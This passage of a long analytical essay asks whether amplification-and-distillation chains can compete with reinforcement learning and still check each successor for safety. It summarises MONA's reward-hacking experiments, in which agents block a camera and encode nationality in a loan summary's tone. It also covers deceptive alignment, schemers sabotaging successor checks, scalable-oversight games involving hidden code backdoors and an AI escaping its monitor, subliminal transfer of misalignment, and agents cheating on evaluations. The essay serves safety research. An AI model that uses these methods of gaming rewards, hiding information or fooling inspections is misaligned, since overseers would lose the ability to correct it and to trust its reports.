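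*The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports similar results, including in subjects other than mathematics. RL sometimes widened the range of problems a model could solve, but the gain didn't always last. On two mathematics tests, models could solve more problems midway through training than at the start, but by the end they could solve fewer than at the start. *The Invisible Leash* also describes a rival view, that RL looks this limited only in subjects that pretraining has already covered thoroughly, and can add much more in others.

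A weakness of pass@k is that it counts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Answers to AIME, a mathematics competition used in many of these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On this measure, RL improved results at every number of attempts, and did so early in training.

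Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On 25 very hard questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24. On AIME it did so for five out of six, and the RL-trained model for four. These samples are small, especially for AIME. The programming results are better evidence, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and base models overtook trained ones there too. The stricter measure also has a weakness, because someone or something has to judge whether each line of reasoning is correct.

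So RL at this scale mostly made models more reliable, although the mathematics scores probably exaggerate how much the base models could do. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would teach a model to solve problems its base model can't, and they suggest that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might. Their experiments can't rule out such gains in frontier developers' much larger training runs.

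Work from 2026 has added a method for exceeding what the base model can do, but hasn't settled the dispute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why the standard method stalls. The model learns by comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training allows eight, all eight will fail 99.2% of the time, leaving nothing to compare. The model therefore learns almost nothing from the problems that most need a new idea. A curriculum tries to avoid this by choosing and ordering problems so that the model can work up to hard ones through others it sometimes solves. If this works widely, the limits found in 2025 came from the training recipe and don't apply to RL in general.

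### What a chain stands to lose

If RL mainly makes existing abilities reliable, a chain doesn't miss out on any abilities by avoiding it, because both approaches can use pretraining. The chain still needs another way to become reliable, since users want one good answer rather than 256 attempts that include one. In the comparison of six algorithms, the base model scored more than 40 points higher with 256 attempts than the trained models did with one. A chain could improve a lot by finding the good attempts and distilling them, without discovering anything new.

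Discovering what the teacher does not know is difficult because human judges are slower than a rival's automatic checks and make more mistakes. On questions that no program can check, a chain with good human judges could be performance-competitive.

If RL does add new abilities, as it did in Go, a chain that learns only from people and their assistants faces a gap that grows as its rivals spend more on RL. More accurate distillation wouldn't close this gap. Amplification would have to make the same discoveries by splitting up problems or thinking for longer. Otherwise, the chain would have to learn from a teacher trained by RL and lose part of its safety argument. The gap would appear first where answers are easiest to check, which includes much of the programming and mathematics used to build the next AI system. A chain that fell behind in those subjects could soon fall behind in everything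 else.

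## Can the scheme use reinforcement learning and stay safe?

The developers of a chain could close that gap by using RL themselves. But RL shapes a system's goals along with its skills, so they would take on some of the risk they chose imitation to avoid. Daniel Kokotajlo set out the problem in 2019, in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*. ("Prosaic" alignment means making AI safe with the kinds of machine learning already in use.)

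### Kokotajlo's dilemma

Kokotajlo starts from a conjecture. The best AI will come from the best algorithms, trained towards the best objectives in the best environments or on the best data, and a system that lacks any of these will be much less competitive. He imagines that the best known route to general intelligence is to evolve giant neural networks in a large collection of video games. One year the networks are as clever as dogs, two years later as chimpanzees, and two years after that as a person with an IQ of 80. A developer who cares about safety wants an AI that debates important questions in front of human judges, and has two options:

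- **Train a system from scratch to win debates.** The developer chooses the objective for safety, but the system never plays the games. If the conjecture is right, it will be much worse at finding the truth than a system that did, if it can debate complex topics at all.
- **Train a system on the games, then retrain it to debate.** This system could be competitive, but it already has goals of its own by the time the retraining starts. It might debate as its trainers wish while keeping those goals, which is the deceptive alignment that Cohen and Hutter tried to rule out for pure imitators.

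A competitive scheme would therefore have to create a misaligned system on purpose and then repair it.

Hubinger replied that amplification rests on a bet that language modelling alone is enough. He argued that if the main purpose of the first highly advanced system is to help build the second, it needs only what language can teach. He thought the bet was probably right, but that people should state it more often. He also saw a safety benefit in knowing what model would get a perfect score, which for imitative amplification is HCH.

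Christiano was sceptical that predicting human text or demonstrations would be competitive, but he didn't think amplification depended on it. He proposed joint training, in which developers train an agent and a question-answerer together so that the question-answerer always "knows everything the agent knows". Suppose an agent that runs a factory has learned that a certain vibration comes before a breakdown. Its overseers should be able to ask the question-answerer why the agent stopped a machine and learn about the vibration. Christiano expected the method to fail if developers added the question-answerer afterwards, because its answers couldn't use the patterns the agent had learned. Without those patterns, it couldn't help people reward the agent properly or recognise catastrophic behaviour.

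Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, would have been nearly as good if it had learned to answer questions at the same time. Christiano thought it probably would, and divided the issue into two questions that researchers can test. The first is whether a network that plays and answers questions needs to be only slightly larger than one that just plays. He considered this reasonably likely, since the network only has to report information it already contains, and called it a key premise of the project. The second is whether training can find such a network in only slightly more time.

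The dilemma also assumes that the best training produces an agent. Kokotajlo initially suspected that even next-word prediction might produce one. To predict a passage, for example, a network might simulate a person deciding what to write, and the simulated person might realise what was going on and play along until training ended. He later conceded that he had doubted too much, and wrote that in practice pretrained language models probably aren't agents and probably don't understand their own situation, although they might become dangerous in the limit.

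That concession covers pretraining, but the leading systems now go through heavy RL afterwards. One participant in the original discussion thought RL was a fad because it had so few commercial uses. Kokotajlo answered that twenty years earlier the same argument would have favoured hand-written symbolic programs over neural networks. RL has since become a standard part of training, and running an agent through many environments for a reward is much more like Kokotajlo's video games than like predicting text. The concession therefore suggests that a pretrained model is a fairly safe starting point for a chain, but it doesn't show that a finished frontier system is.

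The dilemma has therefore narrowed. A developer who starts from the pretrained model goes without whatever RL would have added, unless amplification can supply it. In DeepSeek's model, RL added most of the skill at competition mathematics. Starting from the finished system keeps such skills, but also keeps any goals the RL instilled.

### Approval instead of imitation

Approval-based amplification uses a limited form of RL. The model M writes its own answers, and the human H grades them with M's help. Each answer gets its own reward, so training doesn't encourage M to accept a low grade now for a higher one later.

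This could be faster because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. If H needs an hour to write a good answer and five minutes to grade one, an eight-hour day yields eight demonstrations or 96 grades. Hubinger expects approval to be a richer training signal than a simple automatic measure of the distance between M's answer and H's, but notes that a powerful language model might measure that distance well enough to remove the advantage.

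Approval can also improve the finished system. M may produce an idea that no person in the tree would have had, and H may recognise that it is good. This would help supply the flashes of insight that Hubinger feared a tree of humans couldn't reproduce.

However, the training now leads towards a tree in which people alternate with models, rather than towards HCH, which contains only people. Each model in the tree optimizes for the approval of a person who is consulting an older model, which also optimized for approval. To trust this tree, one would have to understand every model in it.

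Models trained for approval can learn to please H. Suppose one possible answer in 10,000 is wrong but so persuasive that H would grade it above every honest answer. A model that maximises approval would give that answer every time once training had found it, whereas a faithful imitator would give it about as often as H would, which is almost never. Hubinger adds that M might learn to hide facts from H during inspections, or to obscure its internal workings so that H can't see how it gets its grades. But if training on approval makes M more capable, H also has a better assistant for the inspections.

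The effect on competitiveness depends on how quickly bad ideas fail. Developers will notice the problem if a persuasive but useless battery design fails in the laboratory the next day. But if a persuasive but useless economic policy takes ten years to fail, approval-based amplification will look better than imitation until then.

Hubinger mentions that HCH can be recovered if H writes an answer before seeing M's, then grades M's answer by how close it is to its own. But H then has to write its own answer each time it grades one, which removes most of the time savings, and M can no longer earn a high grade for an idea H didn't have.

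### Running amplification alongside RL

In another of Hubinger's proposals, amplification with an auxiliary RL objective, M learns to imitate H as before but also earns a reward when H does well at some task with M's help. Leaving out a further term for safety checks, training reduces

distance from H's answers − λ × H's reward on the task

where λ sets how much the reward counts. Developers could start with a large λ, so that M learns quickly from results, and then lower it to zero. In the limit, M would again be HCH.

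In this version, the reward can speed up training but can't raise the limit on M's final abilities, because the last stage of pure imitation would tend to remove anything M learned through RL that HCH couldn't do. Hubinger notes that the early RL helps only if doing well at the task correlates closely with imitating HCH well. He considers language modelling and winning human approval good candidates for such tasks.

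Developers could instead keep the reward and hold M within a fixed distance of HCH. M might then be better than HCH, but its safety would depend on how they measured the distance and on whether small departures from HCH are harmless. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues consider a similar constraint unreliable in today's language models.

Hubinger's last proposal, amplification alongside RL, resembles Christiano's joint training:

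1. Train an agent by RL with few restrictions, apart from a penalty when H and M judge that it might do something catastrophic.
2. Train M to imitate H working with M, and to tell H whatever H needs to predict the agent's actions.
3. Delete the agent and use only M.

If this works, the agent makes the discoveries and M explains them. In Go, for example, M would have to explain enough about a surprising move for H to have predicted it. Developers could train the agent almost as freely as a rival trains its own. But they need two systems, and the approach loses its appeal if M can't easily keep up with the agent. The agent could also do harm before they delete it, by breaking out of its test environment or by choosing its actions to influence what M learns. Even if all goes well, M still converges towards HCH, so deleting the agent loses anything it learned that people with assistants can't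 understand.

### MONA

Google DeepMind has tested how much performance is lost with a restricted form of RL. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which builds on an earlier idea by Christiano. The method addresses reward hacking, earning a high reward through behaviour the designers wouldn't want if they understood it.

In ordinary RL, the action at step i gets credit for everything that follows. Training favours the action that leads to the highest total of

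rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

where each r is the reward at one step and T is the last step. MONA gives the action credit only for

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer. It has no incentive to prepare a trick now that pays off ten steps later.

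The team's first experiment gave a language model programming problems to solve in two steps. The model wrote ten tests, then a program that had to pass them. Another language model graded the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much they covered. As an invented example, suppose the grader gives thorough tests 1.0 and trivial ones 0.95, and the program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or 100% of the trivial ones. Ordinary RL favours the trivial tests because their total is higher, at 1.95 against 1.6. MONA trains the first step only on the grader's score, so it favours the thorough tests.

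The real models behaved this way. Models trained with ordinary RL wrote easy tests and bad programs that earned high measured rewards. Models trained with MONA, using the same grades, earned lower measured rewards but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The result depends on the grader giving thorough tests slightly higher grades than trivial ones. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said the grader probably did this without being told to, and that this was probably the main reason MONA avoided trivial tests. If both kinds had earned the same grade, training would not have favored either.

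In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention or hint of nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL still reached a nearly perfect score by encoding nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA reached about 70%, which Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe in a blog post, also called *MONA*, as the performance achievable without nationality.

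How much restricting RL reduces a model's usefulness therefore depends on whether the measured reward is what people want. A lender who cared only about repayment would see a loss of 30 percentage points and buy the rival's model, while a lender who wanted the rule about nationality followed would see no loss. In the programming experiment, MONA was the better product, but a developer without the separate tests would have concluded that it was worse.

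The team also tested a small grid world where an agent earns one point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects the box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with another box can score twice. Looking further ahead generally improved performance but also made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the overseer's estimates were noisy, the agent had to look further ahead to finish the task at all, although some settings still gave good results without any cheating.

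MONA loses its protection if the overseer's approval depends on what happens after the action. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision, and the result of that decision determined the approval for the agent's summary. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again. In the safest option that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the job personally, which limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. A less restrictive option, still fairly safe, is for the overseer to judge whether the action will help the agent finish the job. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real outcome and calculates the reward from it, which is ordinary RL.

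Approval that doesn't depend on outcomes rules out some excellent plans along with the bad ones. AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned that move, because no overseer would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA can outperform both humans and imitation learning, but they expect it to earn less measured reward than ordinary RL almost by definition. In 2025 they advised developers not to use it yet, since systems then could do only limited harm.

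None of the three experiments measured how much performance the scheme loses on ordinary work, because each contained a trick that unrestricted RL could learn instead of doing the task well. A commenter on the blog post asked for results on tasks without such tricks. The developers replied that they had tried more realistic settings but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step RL to work on language models, and that the core team had moved on to other projects.

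In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reused the grid world but replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples to recognise good and bad behaviour. The first two rows of the table come from data that DeepMind released, and the third comes from Heath's best run with a calibrated learned overseer.

| Training | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
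| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent didn't cheat, but it usually failed to do the task at all. Heath attributes this to too little training. The run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so we can't infer much about how well a learned overseer would do with full training. The result is also only weak evidence that the method prevents cheating, because the agent could hardly do the task.

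MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step. In the programming experiment, some models wrote programs that simply listed the expected output for each test, and the researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. Lindner argues that such tricks are easier to catch because a single step gives the model fewer ways to mislead people.

Filan raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo that an overseer who imagines the future can imagine it wrongly. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and its overseer approves the first paragraph after picturing a bestseller. If the book will in fact be propaganda for AI, the approval has rewarded the first step of a bad long-term plan. In *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*, Ngo also doubts that short-sighted training can produce capable systems that lack long-term goals. He argues that a system has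 to think about a long period to act competently over it, and that nobody knows how to stop such thinking from becoming goal-directed. MONA removes a reward for long-term scheming, but its developers acknowledge that the system might still scheme for other reasons.

In a chain, the overseer could be the previous model working with a person. One commenter on the blog post suggested using copies of the agent as judges and giving them longer to think, so that the judges improve along with the agent. This is close to approval-based amplification. MONA's results suggest that, for this to work, the amplified overseer has to judge each step before the step's results are known, and each step has to be small enough to judge.

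### Training first and distilling afterwards

Developers could also accept the second half of Kokotajlo's dilemma and try to get a final model without the bad goals. Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned, describes how in *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*. The developers train the strongest model they can, use it to generate examples of good work, and then train a weaker model to imitate those examples. The weaker model could be the pretrained model they started from, before any RL.

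The scheme could need little extra compute. Redwood Research thinks distilling the results of an RL run back into the original pretrained model would take very little compute compared with the RL itself. Thinking Machines Lab's experiment with a teacher and student of the same size supports this. Reproducing the pretraining as well would take more compute. Redwood Research is unsure whether developers could match GPT-4.5's pretrained model by distilling from it with a fifth of its original compute. Distillation would also save less compute if future models did more of their reasoning in internal states that aren't available to the student.

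Distillation can help with safety because developers have more control over its data than over the original training. Suppose a model becomes capable only by training in environments where it often cheats, and the cheating makes it a schemer, a system that pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals. The developers can't discard every attempt that involves cheating, because the model also learns useful skills from those attempts. RL would also train the model to cheat in ways their filter misses. But once the model is capable, they can train it to behave honestly on a chosen set of tasks, remove the remaining examples of cheating and train the student model only on what is left.

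This could fail even with a good filter. If a million examples include 10,000 with subtle cheating, and the filter catches 99% of those, the student still trains on 100 of them. A scheming teacher might also plant examples that look harmless, or quietly sabotage the research it demonstrates. Redwood Research thinks a student could plausibly end up with an internal structure and goals much like its teacher's, even if no single example is bad. If any training that makes a model this capable also tends to make it scheme, choosing better examples may not help.

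A more speculative hope is that the student would only predict what a schemer might do, without becoming one, so its behaviour might be less consistent and easier to correct. Developers could label the strong model's examples as coming from a possibly misaligned AI, add weaker examples labelled as coming from an aligned one, and then do a little RL under the second label. The RL might bring the scheming back, so Redwood Research suggests testing whether the good behaviour persists. It rates techniques of this kind as mildly to moderately promising.

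The method competes well with direct training because it can use everything a direct trainer uses and adds only distillation and filtering. But the dangerous model exists before the safer one does, and a developer in a hurry could release it. The method also loses part of its safety argument. Cohen and Hutter argued that more accurate imitation of humans is safer, but when the teacher is a model that may be a schemer, imitating it more accurately may be more dangerous. The remaining case for safety is that the student starts from a model people have some reason to trust, and that people choose what it learns from.

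## What does it cost to check each successor?

If a student may have picked up its teacher's bad goals, somebody has to check the student before it becomes the next teacher. Checking takes staff, compute and time, and a rival who skips it can use all three to improve capability. The resources a chain needs therefore depend partly on whether each system can do most of the checking of the next.

### The induction argument

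The hope that it can rests on an argument modelled on mathematical induction:

1. People can check the first system themselves, because it is no more capable than they are.
2. If system N is aligned and system N+1 is only slightly stronger, N can help people align N+1 and confirm that they have succeeded.
3. Every system in the chain can therefore be aligned, however far the chain goes beyond human ability.

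*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this plan for AI agents that do alignment research. Copies of agent N work with human researchers to align agent N+1 and to estimate the probability that it isn't a schemer. If the estimate is good enough, agent N+1 goes into use and joins the team that assesses agent N+2.

If the first agent is a schemer, it can sabotage the research on its successor, and then nothing later in the chain is reliable.

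It also needs the steps to stay small. A developer can always make a step smaller by training an intermediate system, as a comment beneath *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* points out, so no weak system has to oversee a vastly stronger one. But each intermediate system adds a training run and a check.

Even with small steps, an aligned predecessor may not be good enough at alignment research to align its successor. If it fails and people know this, the chain stops, which is expensive but safe. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a convincing assessment that contains a mistake nobody notices. They add that, for the induction to continue, agent N+1 must be aligned and people must be able to judge its research well enough to get a sound assessment of agent N+2.

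Unlike the steps of a mathematical induction, each step here has some chance of being wrong, and a bad system may corrupt every system after it. If each assessment is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no mistake. That chance falls to 36% if each assessment is right 95% of the time.

### Aligned parts and inexact copies

Yudkowsky objected to both halves of a round, the amplification and the imitation. He pointed out that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned, and adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person in a room who speaks only English follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room as a whole produces fluent Chinese. If the room orders a meal in Chinese, the person's taste in food doesn't affect the order. The one-day workers in Yudkowsky's example about Hessian-free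 optimisation are in the same position, and an inspector who interviewed them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that good parts make a good whole. He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. He aims to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing any harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still end up carrying out an unaligned optimisation together, in which case "we're back to square one". So developers have to check both each agent and how the agents work together.

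Yudkowsky accepted that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, and this part of Christiano's proposal interested him most. But he thought imitating a person exactly was harder than outperforming them. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could copy a person exactly would therefore have to be very powerful, and developers could build dangerous systems well before they could build it.

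The safety of an inexact copy depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky would still trust a copy that was exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less clever, but not one that people merely couldn't tell from the original, since it might have any flaw that people can't detect. His example is a program that solves Rubik's cubes. Anyone can run it and see that it works, but it is much harder to establish that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

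Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he didn't depend on it. He wanted two kinds of check instead. In the first, informed oversight, a smarter overseer with some access to the system's thinking judges whether an action has hidden bad effects. The second is a search for situations in which the system would behave especially badly, or for proof that there are none. With both in place, imitations could "mess up all over the place" without becoming dangerous. He said that if either check proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

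They also discussed how much checking a chain could include and still be competitive. Christiano had once suggested training many different predictors, testing them against reality wherever they disagreed and discarding the unfaithful ones. Yudkowsky understood this to need a million predictors, and so a millionfold slowdown. He said a scheme would interest him only if its slowdown relative to its rivals were closer to twentyfold. Christiano was stricter and thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". If leading developers' compute grows fivefold a year, as in the earlier example, a twentyfold slowdown means a delay of about 22 months.

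### Inspections that rarely pass

Hubinger's intermittent oversight limits the work of checking by requiring an inspection only when the model's training target changes. A model that fails the inspection can't become part of the next target, so the developers have to train another model.

Suppose training and inspecting one model takes four months, and a fraction q of models pass. The developers then need 1/q attempts on average. If half the models pass, a generation takes eight months. If one in ten passes, it takes 40 months, and a rival that needs a year per generation completes three in that time. Training several candidates at once saves time but not compute. If every model fails for the same reason, more attempts don't help until somebody finds a different way to train.

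When few models pass, those that do are also less likely to be good. Suppose one model in ten is good, and the inspection passes every good model and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 good and 45 bad ones pass, so 31% of the models that pass are bad. If nine in ten were good, only about 0.6% of the models that pass would be bad. Developers who keep training until something passes are partly selecting for models that can fool the inspection.

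If models fail mainly because they are too opaque, as Hubinger feared, better transparency tools would speed up a chain more than faster training would.

### How large should each step be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker language models supervise stronger ones. They used four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it:

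- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy who eliminates one of them every night.
- **Debate.** Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who can't see the source text picks one.
- **Backdoor Code.** A model hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests, and the overseer inspects the code.
- **Wargames.** One model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates five months of events and decides whether the AI got out.

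They took each model's general ability from its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and fitted curves relating it to skill in each game. From these curves they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger system would win ten votes out of eleven. The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate overseers:

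| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate isn't really an exception, because a judge would be right half the time by guessing. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

In Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped overseers but hardly helped their opponents. In Backdoor Code, it helped opponents more, mainly because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

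To see what this implies for step size, suppose developers want to move up by 400 points. At equal general ability, the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the check, and each further point of general ability adds a point of skill on both sides. By the Elo formula, a check across a gap of g points then succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((g − 400)/400))

All the checks have to succeed, and each takes six weeks. Halving the step doubles the number of checks:

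| Checks | Gap per check | Each succeeds | All succeed | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 50% | 50% | 6 weeks |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% | 12 weeks |
| 4 | 100 points | 85% | 52% | 24 weeks |
| 8 | 50 points | 88% | 37% | 48 weeks |

The first halving of the gap makes the chain safer, but the next two make it slower and less safe. This overseer would fail one time in eleven even with no gap, so every additional check adds a chance of failure. If the overseer had no advantage at equal ability, a single check would succeed 9% of the time and two checks 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in that case when both sides gain equally from greater ability.

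When the check strongly favours the overseer, more steps are worthwhile as the total gap grows. In the limit, Engels and colleagues find that the best number of steps is the total gap multiplied by ln 10 / 400, or one check for about every 174 points. Smaller steps therefore can't replace a good check, and a developer would do better to improve the check before choosing the step size.

These percentages come from games in which the opponents always tried to win, because their prompts told them to, so they are not chances of catastrophe. Most successors may not be trying to deceive anyone. If one successor in 20 were misaligned and a check caught half of those, 2.5% of successors would be misaligned and undetected. The games are also much simpler than a real inspection. Finally, the calculation treats every check as independent, but if each overseer inherits its predecessor's blind spots,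 a system that gets past one check will probably get past the next.

### Traits that pass through clean data

Text is easier to read than a network, but checking the teacher's examples instead of the student can miss traits that the student learns from them, as Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. A model instructed to love cats continued lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removed any output that contained anything but numbers. A student trained on those lists sometimes came to name cats as its favourite animal. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), a teacher can pass on misalignment in the same way when it shares a base model with its student.

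The proposed explanation is that two copies of the same network respond alike to training. The changes that made the teacher favor cats also slightly altered the numbers it wrote, and a student that learns to write those numbers changes in a similar direction. A reader who doesn't know the network can't see the alteration in the numbers.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small matrices added to a network and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. Wolves appeared in 50% of one student's answers with the instructions used in its training, but in only 13% without any instructions, compared with 9% before training.

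Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, report the opposite about LoRA, having transferred a preference for an animal while training all the weights of a small model. They also found much weaker transfer between models that shared no starting weights, training data or architecture. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than any student in a control group, typically by 35 percentage points. Across different architectures, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points.

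Training a student model on more of its teacher's output may worsen the transfer of hidden traits. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a measure of the transferred trait rose from 2.0 with 10,000 of the teacher's examples to 8.5 with 60,000. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment also passed to students through on-policy distillation, in which the students wrote all their own text and the teacher only scored it.

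This is a problem for the cheapest ways to run a chain, which use a teacher and student of the same origin. On-policy distillation between such models lost almost no capability in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, but a shared origin also makes hidden traits most likely to pass to the student. Redwood Research's idea of distilling a suspect model back into its own pretrained version has the same weakness. A student from a different base would inherit less, but the developers would have to pay for a second pretrained model. If the teacher is aligned, though, the effect might help by passing on good traits that nobody thought to demonstrate.

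One way to inspect the student may take little work. Egan and colleagues train a student on several unrelated sets of the teacher's data and look for a change in its weights that recurs in all of them, which separates the hidden trait from what the student learns about each task. They can then amplify that change to see what the trait is, or remove it with almost no loss of performance. So far they have shown this only for preferences about animals.

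### Can predecessors do the checking cheaply?

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing almost everything over to AIs, including building and aligning their own successors, dealing with outside threats and making the strategic decisions, because human supervision would eventually be too slow to compete. The first AIs to take over would only have to be aligned and wise enough to make the next generation better on both counts, and each generation would then do the same for the one after it.

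Redwood Research defines a "deference-goodness tax" as the research effort needed to keep this process on course, as a share of the effort that goes into capability. If reaching some level of capability would take six months with all research devoted to it, a 10% tax raises this to 6.6 months, a 100% tax to a year, and a 1,000% tax to five and a half years. Redwood Research considers the whole range possible but expects the tax to become small eventually, partly because abundant AI labour should help safety work more than capability work.

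It tentatively estimates that, given a good start and a lead of about a month, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. But a good start requires AIs that aren't schemers, and the estimate mostly leaves the problem of scheming aside. People would also need at least a few months beforehand to make the handover safe. Because this human work would take most of the total time, having AIs that work 500 times as fast as people instead of 20 times would save little.

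The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a more modest target, an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, and that it would make the rest of the work much faster. People could still supervise without delaying the work if they read the research as it appears and step in only when they find a problem.

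Even with such an AI, developers might give the work too little time, compute, money or staff. Carlsmith calls these practical failures extremely serious. His answer is simply that somebody has to do the work and developers have to restrain capabilities long enough for it to happen. He is most hopeful about research that experiments or formal proofs can check. Conceptual research is harder to automate because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, and experts already disagree about which existing work is good.

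In August 2026, Anthropic published a test at the easier end of this range. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known faults to correct in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

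The best methods reduced all ten faults on tests the agents hadn't worked on, and still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers had proposed methods, the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their ideas while the researchers couldn't, and because their score was the best of about 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 plus the training compute.

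In another experiment, which comes closer to the step from N to N+1, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, while the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and even a matching audit score wouldn't mean that the two models would behave alike outside the audit.

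In the main experiments, the corrections made the small models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's safeguard against lost capability would reliably detect only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. If a chain lost that much in every generation, the losses could compound like those from distillation.

A monitor also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The paper version's narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), fits the evidence better. The agents could correct these faults because someone had already built tests for them.

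Checking a successor also means looking for faults that nobody has a test for, and deciding what conclusion the imperfect evidence supports. Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI agents doing this work to be harder to catch than human mistakes. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

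Evidence from many copies of one model is also less independent than it looks. Suppose five tests each miss a schemer 10% of the time. All five miss it once in 100,000 cases if the tests are independent, but once in ten if they share a mistaken assumption and always fail together. Each test's miss rate is the same in both cases, so someone has to judge which case applies. In most sciences, later experiments would expose an error in that judgement, but here the developers might discover it only after deploying a misaligned system.

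These harder checks may also be slow, however cheap the labour becomes. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. But some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and only in a small share of runs. If each trial takes three days, 100 trials in sequence take 300 days, while a rival working on capability can often see within hours whether a change has helped.

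## Which approach do markets and races favour?

A developer that spends 300 days checking a successor can still come first if its lead is long enough, and can make money if customers value what the checks achieve. Without an agreement among developers, little else protects a slower method.

### A race between two teams

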